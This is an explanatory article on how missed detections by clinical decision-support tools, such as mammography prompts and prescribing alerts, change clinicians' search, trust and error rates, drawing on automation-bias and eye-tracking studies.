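# How missed detections by clinical decision-support tools affect clinicians' attention and errors

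## What it means for a clinical tool to miss something

Clinical decision-support tools are computer programs that give doctors, nurses and other clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Some search medical images for signs of disease. Others check drug orders against the patient's electronic record, estimate the risk of an illness, or set the order in which specialists read scans. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) has been sold since 1998, and electronic prescribing systems with built-in warnings are now routine.

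All clinical decision-support tools miss some patients. A *tool miss*, or false negative, occurs when a patient has the condition and the tool either does not flag it or flags the wrong place. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a flag on a patient who does not have the condition, or on a spot in an image where it is absent. In most settings a clinician still looks at the case and may catch a problem the tool missed. The harm from tool misses therefore depends on how often clinicians catch these problems, and on whether working with the tool makes them less likely to do so.

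### What reaches the clinician

On a medical image, the usual output is a *prompt*, a mark that draws the eye to one area. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates this software as a medical device, says in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) that the software directs attention to parts of an image that may show an abnormality, and the clinician interprets the image. In mammography, the radiologist typically reads the images first, then switches on the prompts and checks for anything overlooked.

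Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues point out in *Computer Aided Detection* that a tool can miss a cancer either by placing no prompts or by placing them only on healthy tissue. An image without prompts looks clean to the radiologist, whereas misplaced prompts give the radiologist something to examine and dismiss while the cancer is elsewhere. Neither kind of image looks unusual, since the mammography tool they studied produced about two prompts per case in one evaluation, and healthy women's images had many of them. For an experiment reported in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) assembled 20 cancers that the tool had missed, of which nine had no prompt and eleven had prompts only in the wrong place.

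An *alert* is a message about a patient or an order, usually inside the electronic record. Examples in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) include warnings about interacting drugs, a redundant test, and low potassium in a patient who is about to receive the heart drug digoxin. When an alert system misses a problem with an order, no alert appears, the order goes through, and the screen looks the same as it would if the order were safe. The screen also looks the same if the software never checks for that kind of problem, and a clinician may not know which problems it covers.

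Some tools change only the order in which clinicians review cases. Radiologists read from a worklist, a queue of unread images, and triage software notifies them when an image looks urgent. The FDA created a regulatory class for this software in 2018, at the request of the company Viz.ai, and codified it in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Software in this class doesn't mark the image or remove cases from the queue. A miss leaves the ill patient's scan in its ordinary place in the queue, possibly behind other patients' scans that the software did flag. The FDA lists both effects among the risks of the class. When the radiologist opens the scan, nothing on it shows that the software examined it and found nothing.

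Finally, a tool can miss something by giving an explicit result, such as the word "negative" or a low score. For example, software for computer-assisted diagnosis can estimate the probability that a lump in the lung is malignant, and a miss is a reassuringly low probability for a patient who has cancer. Whether a given score counts as a miss depends on the threshold someone has set for acting on it. Lowering the threshold catches some cases that would otherwise be missed, but also causes false alarms for some healthy patients.

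A miss may be most persuasive when the tool states that the case is normal. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the tendency to accept a machine's guidance and stop looking for confirmation is reportedly strongest then, though this is a second-hand report from a review and deserves moderate weight. A miss can also go uncorrected without influencing a clinician's judgment. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA describes software that would declare some patients' scans normal so that no clinician reads them. (The guidance calls this "computer-triage", although the triage software in the 2020 class leaves every scan in the queue.) If no one reads the scan, the tool's miss is final unless the disease is discovered some other way.

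### Four outcomes and 1,000 patients

A patient either has the condition or does not, and the tool either flags the patient or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. It flags 80% of the ill patients and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
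| Tool does not flag the patient | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four rates summarize the table:

- *Prevalence* is the share of all patients who have the condition: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag: 855 of 950, or 90%.
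- The *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged patients who are in fact ill: 10 of 865, or about 1.2%.

Sensitivity and the false omission rate give opposite impressions of the same ten missed patients. The tool misses one in five ill patients, which is a failure of sensitivity, but the false omission rate is low because only about one in 86 patients without a flag is ill. Clinicians therefore rarely encounter a miss in daily work. A clinician who saw 20 patients a week, flagged or not, would encounter one about every five weeks and might not recognize it at the time. That clinician would also get nearly two false alarms a week, because 95 of the 135 flags are wrong. Clinicians thus have a reason to trust the absence of a flag, which is almost always right even though most flags are wrong.

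Much of that reliability comes from the patients and owes nothing to the tool. Software that never flagged anybody would also be "right" about 95% of its unflagged patients, simply because 95% of them are well. What the tool in the example adds is a reduction in the risk of an unflagged patient from 5% to 1.2%. Writing $p$ for prevalence, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity, the general relation is

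$$\text{false omission rate} = \frac{(1-Se)\,p}{(1-Se)\,p + Sp\,(1-p)}$$

If a tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity and 0.5% of patients are ill, its false omission rate is about 0.1%, meaning that roughly one in 900 unflagged patients is ill. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the rate is about 18% if half the patients are ill. Investigators often use an *enriched test set*, which contains more disease or more tool errors than practice does, so the absence of a flag in their studies is much less reliable evidence that a patient is well than it is in a clinic.

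Real products show the same pattern. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, gives test results for a triage tool that looks for pneumothorax (air leaked into the space around a lung) on chest X-rays. On 619 films, 139 of them positive, the tool had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%. Those figures imply eight missed cases among about 444 unflagged films, a false omission rate of about 1.8%, even though more than a fifth of all the films were positive. At a prevalence of 2%, the same tool would miss about one case in every 770 unflagged films.

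A clearance summary on the website of Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, describes software that moves suspicious screening mammograms up the worklist. The software has a sensitivity of 84.4% and flags 6.37% of examinations, after adjustment to the screening population. About 94 of every 100 women get no flag, and these women have nearly 16% of the cancers the software could have found.

Misses are harder to count when a tool places prompts on an image, because the location of each prompt matters. If a tool marks healthy tissue on the image of a woman who has cancer, a count by patient that ignored location would record a success. Alberdi and colleagues count it as a miss, which is sensible because the mark doesn't direct the radiologist to the cancer.

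### The tool's miss and the clinician's miss

A *clinician miss* is a clinician's failure to act on a condition that is present, whether or not the tool flagged it. A clinician's sensitivity and specificity are calculated in the same way as a tool's, but are based on which cases the clinician acts on rather than which cases the tool flags. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist's sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls for further tests.

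Even this definition leaves some cases unclear, because radiologists sometimes recall a woman who has cancer on the basis of a feature that is not cancerous. In a re-analysis of mammography reports on cancer cases, Alberdi and colleagues found that this happened in about 13.5% of recalls, with or without the tool. Counted by patient, these recalls are correct, and the woman gets further tests, but the radiologist has not identified the cancer.

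A tool and a clinician can each miss something the other catches, but their misses tend to fall on the same patients. Faint or ambiguous cancers, for example, are hard for both software and people to detect. The clearest figures come from a British trial in which 50 experienced readers of mammograms judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with a tool's prompts and once without. Alberdi and colleagues analyzed the trial data and found that, without the tool, readers made 741 wrong decisions out of 2,994 about cancers, an error rate of about 25%. Of those errors, 314 were on cancers that the tool would have marked correctly, and 427 were on cancers that the tool missed too.

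This overlap limits how much a tool can help. If every reader had recalled every cancer the tool correctly prompted, and still caught the others they had found, the error rate would have fallen only to about 14%. The overlap also makes harm harder to measure. If a hospital's radiologists miss far more cancers when the tool misses them than when it marks them, that shows little about the tool's influence, because the radiologists might have missed the same difficult cancers without it.

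The informative comparison is how likely clinicians are to miss the ill patients whom the tool misses when they use it, versus how likely they are to miss the same patients, or an equivalent group, without it. If the two probabilities are equal, the tool has merely failed to help. If the probability is higher with the tool, the tool has caused clinicians to miss some patients they would otherwise have caught.

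Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for alerts in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients in a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one medicine unsafe for that patient, so the "condition" to detect was a prescribing error. In some scenarios the software warned of the error, in some it failed to, and in some it made no checks and the students knew this. The researchers assigned scenarios to these three setups at random, so the harder scenarios were not concentrated where the software failed. Students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios without software checks and in 77.8% of those where the software was running but gave no warning.

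The gap of nearly 29 percentage points appeared even though the students could consult a drug reference throughout and had been told always to double-check the alerts against it. However, whenever the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine, it also raised a false alarm about a safe one. Some of the extra misses may therefore reflect the distraction of the wrong alert, or the impression that the software had already found the problem, and the experiment cannot separate these from the effect of a missing alert alone. The participants were also students, and few had any training in electronic prescribing. When radiologists read images, their sensitivity likewise fell for cancers that the tool had missed.

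Such a tool can still do more good than harm overall. When the software in the experiment warned correctly, students missed the error in only 8.3% of scenarios. At the experiment's error rates, clinicians in the example of 1,000 patients would miss about 25 of the 50 ill patients without the tool and about 11 with it (three of the 40 it flags and eight of the ten it does not). Among those ten, however, the number missed by clinicians would rise from about five to about eight, and an evaluation that reported only the total would not show this increase. These estimates use students' error rates in a simulation and assume that the ten patients are no harder to diagnose than the other 40, which the mammography data make doubtful.

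Researchers distinguish *omission errors*, in which a clinician fails to act because the tool gave no warning, from *commission errors*, in which a clinician takes a wrong action because the tool advised it, such as withholding a safe medicine after a false alert. Omission errors are hard to count because it is hard to show that the missing warning caused the failure. Roughly half the students missed the dangerous medicine even without software checks, so a single miss after a missing alert can't be attributed to the missing alert. Only a comparison between groups can show how many additional misses it caused. Lyell and colleagues use "omission error" more loosely, for any prescribing error that a student failed to detect, including in the scenarios without software checks.

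*Automation bias* means giving a tool's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and it can produce errors of both kinds. The FDA treats it as people's tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, whereas Alberdi and colleagues use the term for any situation in which people make more errors with a computer's help than without it. Their definition is easier to test, but it includes cases in which nobody was careless or trusted the tool too much.

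Two further terms describe the behaviour behind the errors: *compliance* is acting when the tool gives an alert, and *reliance* is holding back one's own checks when it gives none. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* treats them as separate forms of response to a warning system. The idea goes back to a laboratory task in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of an on-off warning indicator. A nurse who has learned to ignore a noisy alarm shows low compliance, but may still rely on it by assuming that all is well whenever it is silent. Reliance is not always a mistake. In the example, a clinician who skipped a second look at all 865 unflagged patients would save a great deal of time and be right about 855 of them, but the other ten, who are ill, would not get that second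 look.

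## What readers of medical images do when the tool marks nothing

The best evidence on how a tool's misses affect clinicians comes from mammography, where investigators can show the same images to readers with and without the tool's prompts. Readers are the people who interpret screening mammograms. In Britain they include specially trained radiographers as well as radiologists. Two studies, 22 years apart, deliberately included many cancers that the tool had missed. In both, readers found far fewer of those cancers with the tool than without it. Both studies were small, and the reason for the drop is still unclear.

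The earlier investigation grew out of the British trial with 50 readers. Taylor and colleagues ran that trial to find out whether less qualified staff, mainly radiographers, could replace a radiologist as second reader with a tool's help. The readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. They read the images with and without prompts, in random order and at least a week apart. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

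An average near zero can hide effects that run in opposite directions. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (CAD is computer-aided detection), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) re-examined individual decisions and found that a reader's recall decision on a case differed between the readings with and without the tool about 28% of the time. Much of this is probably noise, since experts often change their minds when they see a case again. But readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman's mammogram without the tool consistently tended to move towards not recalling her when they had it, and there was no such shift for cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers took the absence of prompts as reassurance. The pattern is weak evidence on its own, because a reader who hesitates over a normal image on one occasion will often hesitate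 less on another, with or without a tool.

### A test set in which the tool usually fails

The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed, too few to show how readers respond to a miss. Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The tool had marked ten of these cancers correctly and missed the other 20, which were described earlier. Twenty readers from the trial read this set with the prompts.

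The tool missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with roughly 30% in the trial's own sets. Readers who noticed the change might have stopped relying on the tool, so the investigators disguised it. They kept the set the same size as before, kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers had already seen, and chose healthy cases on which the tool raised false alarms about as often as usual.

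With the prompts, readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, against 76% in the trial. Alberdi and colleagues had planned only to estimate how often readers go wrong when the tool does. Because the figure was so low, they added a comparison without the tool to check whether it had misled the readers or these cancers were unusually hard to see. Nineteen other readers went through the same 60 cases unaided and recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

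| Type of case | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no prompts (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong place (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Healthy, no prompts (18 cases) | 94% | 88% |
| Healthy, with prompts (12 cases) | 92% | 87% |

The differences are statistically significant for both kinds of tool miss but not for correctly marked cancers. Among the healthy cases, the difference is significant only for images without prompts.

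However, the readers with the tool recalled fewer women in every row of the table. A group more reluctant to recall anyone would also have lower sensitivity and higher specificity, even if the tool had no influence on them. The investigators couldn't rule this out by assigning readers at random, because they thought of the second study only after seeing the results of the first.

The nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should if anything have helped, gives a rough estimate of the general difference between the groups. Subtracting it leaves about 16 of the 25 points for cancers with no prompts, but only about 4 of the 13 points for cancers with misplaced ones. This assumes that reluctance to recall accounts for the same number of points on easy and hard cancers, which may well be false. Still, it suggests that the evidence is much stronger for images with no prompts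 at all. The readers' qualifications also count against the idea that the group with the tool was just weaker, since 12 of its 20 members were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 who read unaided.

Some of the cancers may also not have been visible to any reader. Six senior readers from the unaided group looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. From their ratings, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six cancers, four of which had no prompts, were probably undetectable on a mammogram. When these six cancers were excluded, readers with the tool recalled 61% of the women with cancer, and readers without it recalled 73%. The figures were 33% and 54% for cancers with no prompts, and 55% and 67% for cancers with misplaced prompts.

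So invisible cancers explain much of the low sensitivity in both groups but little of the gap between them. However, only five cancers without prompts remained. The 33% and 54% come from many readers' decisions about those five, and a different five might have given quite different figures.

The study seems to have hidden the tool's poor performance from the readers, although the tool missed two cancers in three during the session. Ten of the 20 readers with the tool returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought it had missed the same share of cancers as in the trial, and eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier. Five found the prompts more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

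### The same test with current software

The tool in those studies was an early one that put prompts on most healthy women's images. Readers might treat a modern AI system differently. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with Lunit's software, which scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and in this study put a prompt on any region scoring 10 or more. Forty of the women had cancer, and the AI missed 14 of these cancers. It also raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

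For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives a p-value of 0.002 for this difference.

By contrast, readers made fewer false recalls with the AI's false prompts on screen than without them. For the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. In one example from AuntMinnie's report, the AI had placed three prompts on a healthy woman's images, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious unaided, but only two did with AI. A low score may reassure readers even when it comes with a prompt, or the readers may have had doubts about some other spot and dropped them when the AI left it unmarked.

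The readers again recalled fewer women with the tool, whether or not that was the right decision. Session order could explain this, because every reader did the unaided session first. If readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second session, sensitivity on the AI's misses would fall and specificity on its false alarms would rise, even if the AI had no effect. Memory is a smaller concern, because readers who remembered a case after six weeks would probably repeat their earlier decision, which would shrink the difference between sessions.

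The two studies have different weaknesses. Alberdi and colleagues compared different people, so differences between the groups could explain their result, but session order can't, because no reader saw the cases twice. Taib and colleagues compared each reader with himself or herself, which removes differences between groups but means session order could have affected the result. Both results could be artefacts, but they would need different causes that happened to bias them in the same direction. It is more likely that readers really do miss more cancers when the tool has missed them, although neither study shows precisely how many more.

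*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues acknowledged testing only one company's software, having few healthy cases that the AI correctly left unmarked, and using readers with limited experience of AI. The 2004 readers, by contrast, had learned during the trial what the tool could do. If the 2026 result is right, readers don't need long experience with a particular tool before the absence of marks affects them.

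### What the eye tracker recorded

On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI in one group of cases, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but published accounts differ on which group. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the AI's misses, while the conference abstract by Taib and colleagues attributes them to its false alarms. Hall also attributes them to false alarms, quoting the researchers' interpretation as "a quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts" (FP means false positive). The researchers' own wording should carry more weight than a news summary, so the shorter fixations are best read as a response to false alarms, not as evidence about misses.

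Readers using AI spent a median of 25 seconds on images with no visible prompts and 34 seconds on images with four or more. This doesn't show that they hurried through the unmarked images, because checking each prompt takes time and images with many prompts may also be more complicated.

The remaining measure is the fixation rate. Taib and colleagues interpret its fall as a sign that readers searched less and therefore failed to detect lesions, but the change is very small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. The rate fell by about 6%, from roughly twelve recorded fixations to eleven in a 25-second reading, while sensitivity fell by almost half.

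### Searching less, or seeing the sign and dismissing it

A missing prompt could lead a reader to miss a cancer in two ways. The reader may search less thoroughly, or stop sooner, and never notice the abnormality. Or the reader may notice it, hesitate, and decide it is harmless because the tool has not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues proposed both explanations and thought they might operate together. In the second, readers use the tool to judge whether an abnormality is malignant, which its makers never intended. But readers who know that the tool marks nearly everything may reasonably conclude that an unmarked spot is unlikely to matter.

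Eye tracking could in principle distinguish these explanations by showing whether readers look at the cancers they miss. If readers search less when they use the tool, they should look at those cancers less often. If they see the abnormality and dismiss it, they should look at it about as often as they would without the tool, and perhaps for longer while they decide. To settle the question, a study would need to compare, with and without the tool, the share of cancers that readers looked at but still missed.

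A fixation rate for the whole case doesn't show how often readers looked at the tumour. Losing one fixation in twelve may lead to a missed diagnosis if it would have fallen on the tumour, but does no harm if it would have fallen on healthy tissue. The small average change therefore doesn't rule out reduced search as the cause, though it gives little reason to prefer that explanation.

Even without a tool, people often miss things they have looked at. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, cite an earlier study of lung cancer screening in which readers never fixated about a third of the chest nodules they missed, so they must have fixated the other two-thirds, at least briefly, without reporting them. In six experiments of their own, Drew and Williams gave observers feedback on which areas they had and hadn't looked at, and it did not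 help. If people missed targets mainly because they left parts of the image unsearched, this feedback should have helped, although it may also have distracted them.

Several of the mammography results fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. In the British trial, readers became less inclined to recall healthy women they had been unsure about, which seems like a change in how they judged something they had already seen. The rise in specificity on the AI's false alarms in 2026 is similar. Those readers had been recalling healthy women because something looked suspicious, and they stopped when AI was on the screen. But a less thorough search could also reduce false recalls, because readers would notice fewer suspicious-looking spots, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

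Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong suggestions more directly. They gave radiologists suggested BI-RADS categories, which rate how suspicious a mammogram looks, and told them the suggestions came from an AI system. According to *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a summary by the Radiological Society of North America, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct, and in fewer than 20% when it was wrong. Among radiologists averaging more than 15 years' experience, accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong.

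These radiologists had to decide how serious the findings were, and their answers followed the suggestion. It is therefore plausible that readers could also change their minds about a visible abnormality when an AI system doesn't mark it. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a miss. A wrong category can be too high as well as too low, the interface could also display a heatmap that drew attention to part of the image, and these figures are for readings with right and wrong suggestions, with no comparison to unaided reading.

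In 2004, the loss was 13 points for cancers where the tool's prompts were misplaced and 25 points for cancers where it gave none. The cancer was unmarked in both cases, so the difference suggests that readers did not simply dismiss every spot the tool had left unmarked. They may have taken the absence of any prompts as a sign that the whole case was normal, but kept looking when there was a prompt to check. Alternatively, some readers may have recalled women because of the misplaced prompt without noticing the cancer. Alberdi and colleagues would have counted these recalls as correct because they counted any recall of a woman with cancer that way.

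### How much of the image readers look at

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that tools change how radiologists search, though the AI in this study mostly helped. The study tracked radiologists' eyes while they read mammograms with and without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, their fixations covered 11.1% of the breast without AI and 9.5% with it. The time they spent looking at areas that contained a lesion rose from 4.4 seconds without AI to 5.4 seconds with it.

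The narrower search did no harm on average. Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate overall at detecting cancer with AI, although Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade publication, reports no significant difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Even without AI, the radiologists looked directly at only about a ninth of the breast, so a good search doesn't require looking directly at all of it. An accurate tool lets them spend less time on healthy tissue and more on lesions.

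If readers look at less of the breast because the tool's prompts draw their attention elsewhere, a cancer the tool doesn't mark is more likely to lie in the part they skip. Average accuracy can still improve if the gains on correctly marked cancers outweigh these losses. This is consistent with readers doing much worse on 14 cases the AI missed in one study and better on average in another. In RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, Gommers describes the AI's marks as visual cues and warns against relying too heavily on suggestions that may be wrong.

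Prompts don't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists read images on which the software drew boxes around suspicious areas from the start. They found lesions sooner and spent longer on them, but they also took longer over the whole image and looked at more of the lungs. The pilot measured the effect of displaying boxes, so it didn't test how radiologists search when the software has found nothing. Its results do show that findings from mammography may not carry over to other images. Evidence on incorrect AI results outside mammography is also limited. For *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, for instance, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) studied six radiologists reading chest X-rays.

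Laboratory experiments on visual search suggest that timing is one reason for such differences. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes work by Kunar and colleagues, which found that accurate prompts help people find rare targets, while inaccurate prompts lead them to miss more cancers. The problem seems worse when the marks are visible from the start than when they appear after the viewer's first decision, according to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, which cites Kunar's work and earlier work by Drew and colleagues.

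Showing prompts only after readers have searched the films themselves may not be a complete safeguard, however. Alberdi and colleagues told their readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, but readers with the tool still missed more of the unmarked cancers than readers without it. The prompts were on a paper printout that came with the films, so some readers may have looked at them early. If readers followed the instruction, reduced search is a less plausible explanation, because they would have finished searching before learning that the tool had marked nothing.

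### Which readers lose the most

Computer aids can harm some readers' performance more than others'. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial, which had found no average effect, to see whether some readers had gained and others had lost. They measured the difficulty of each cancer, $d$, as the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader's discriminating ability, $s$, as unaided sensitivity plus unaided specificity minus one. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 on $s$ and a perfect reader 1; the trial's readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

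Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted one statistical model to the decisions readers made with prompts and another to the decisions they made without them. Each model estimates the probability $p$ that a reader of ability $s$ recalls a woman whose cancer has difficulty $d$. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two:

$$\text{impact}(d,s) = p_{\text{with}}(d,s) - p_{\text{without}}(d,s)$$

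The researchers estimated how the tool changed each reader's chance of missing each cancer. The estimates suggested a dividing line between 44 less discriminating readers and the six most discriminating ones. The researchers also separated 45 easier cancers from the 15 that at least half the readers had missed. With the tool, the 44 readers' sensitivity for the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or less than one extra cancer found per reader. The six most discriminating readers' sensitivity for the harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about two more cancers missed per reader.

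The tool's misses could explain this pattern. A reader who would have missed a hard cancer anyway can't be made to miss it by the tool, so the readers most at risk are those skilled enough to find it unaided. The tool had correctly marked only four of the 15 hard cancers. But when Povyakalo and colleagues divided the cancers by whether the tool had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect in either group, so the link between the tool's misses and the best readers' losses is an inference.

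The result may also reflect regression to the mean. The researchers picked the six best readers by their unaided scores, and some of those readers had probably been lucky, so they would do somewhat worse on the other reading regardless of the tool. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, so this is only weak evidence against regression to the mean.

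The size of the fall is slightly better evidence that skilled readers suffer most. Unaided, the six readers had recalled about 40% of the women with hard cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. A loss of 14.5 points would take them to about 26%. If luck alone had raised their rate, it should have fallen back towards the other readers' rate, not below it. But with six readers and 15 cancers, the confidence interval is so wide that luck could still account for most of the drop. The researchers also chose their cutoffs after looking at the results, and they call the analysis exploratory. The finding is a good reason to examine skilled readers separately in future trials, but not yet a reason to believe that they suffer most.

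In the other studies, experience only partly protected readers from the AI's errors. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong, but still chose the right category less than half the time. The readers studied by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience, yet their sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on the AI's misses. These results do not contradict those of Povyakalo and colleagues, because years of practice are not the same as accuracy on a set of test cases.

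### From test sets to ordinary screening

All the experiments with deliberately wrong output used test sets with a higher proportion of cancers than a screening population. Half the women in the 2004 set had cancer, as did two-thirds of those in the 2026 set. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, says in *Diagnostic Imaging* that about 0.4% of a North American screening population has cancer. At that rate, a tool with 80% sensitivity would miss a cancer in about one of every 1,250 women screened. In the test sets, tool misses made up a third of the cases in 2004 and nearly a quarter in 2026.

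Wolfe points out that people miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. Cancers are rarer in the clinic than in these experiments, so readers there probably miss more of them, with or without a tool. It isn't clear how this changes the gap between aided and unaided readers. The gap could be wider in practice, because an unmarked image is almost always normal there and readers have more reason to trust the lack of a mark. It could also be narrower, because a missing mark does no further harm when the reader would have missed a faint cancer unaided. Alberdi and colleagues note that prevalence can't explain the difference they found, as both groups saw the same images. But they also cite earlier research in which readers' accuracy in tests was only weakly related to their accuracy in the clinic. The 25-point and 32-point drops are best treated as evidence that the effect exists,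 not as estimates of its size in a screening programme.

Results from actual screening are encouraging on average. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial that compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by two people in nearly 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

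Readers in such a programme could still be missing cancers that they would have caught without the AI. The trial compared two complete ways of running a screening service, and a cancer that both the AI and the reader missed counts as one missed cancer, whatever caused the reader's error.

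## Why clinicians come to trust the absence of an alert

The mammography results suggest that many clinicians who use a tool every day learn to treat an unmarked case as probably normal. They are usually right, but this becomes a problem when they trust the tool more than its accuracy warrants and nothing in their daily work corrects that trust.

Meyer separated compliance from reliance because compliance should depend on how often alerts are right, and reliance on how often the absence of an alert is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, these figures were about 30% and 99%, so a clinician could reasonably doubt the tool's alerts and still skip further checks when it gave none.

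False alarms should therefore make people less willing to act on alerts, and misses should make them less willing to skip their own checks, but neither error should affect the other habit. In practice, people's trust doesn't follow accuracy very closely. In the experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students adjusted only partly to the warnings' accuracy and were still responding to worthless ones at the end. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging, as a prompt is on a mammogram.

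### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested the prediction on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge whose needle sometimes left its permitted range. The range changed on every trial, so reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. The needle left the range in half of the 80 test trials, which lasted 30 seconds each.

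One group of students worked without help. In the other three groups, a recorded voice announced failures. It made no errors in one group, gave 32 false alarms in another, and missed 32 failures in the third. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether their answer was right.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
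|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were correct | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Trials without an alert in which nothing was wrong | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Seconds to respond after a correct alert | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses affected only reliance, as predicted. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its rare alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid. But they also watched the gauge themselves, and overlooked only 5% of the failures that the aid missed. This extra vigilance led them to report a failure on 18% of the trials where the aid had correctly given no alert, compared with 8% in the group with false alarms. It also made their tracking worse than that of students with the perfect aid.

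False alarms affected both habits. Students took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted about a third of the false ones. They also tracked the target less well before any alert had sounded, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses and 98 and 131 in the other two. With this aid, the absence of an alert was always right, so these students could have ignored the gauge until they heard one, but their tracking scores suggest that they kept looking at it.

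Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are more damaging than misses. The evidence is mixed, because the groups had only seven or eight students each and the difference in tracking between the two unreliable aids was not statistically significant. Students whose aid gave false alarms may also have glanced at the gauge early because they expected an alert, rather than because they relied on the aid less. That aid gave an alert on 72 of 80 trials, so they almost always needed to check the gauge. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation, but noted that preparation should have made decisions faster, and these students' decisions were slower.

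Eye-tracking results are consistent with this. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked while flying a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks.

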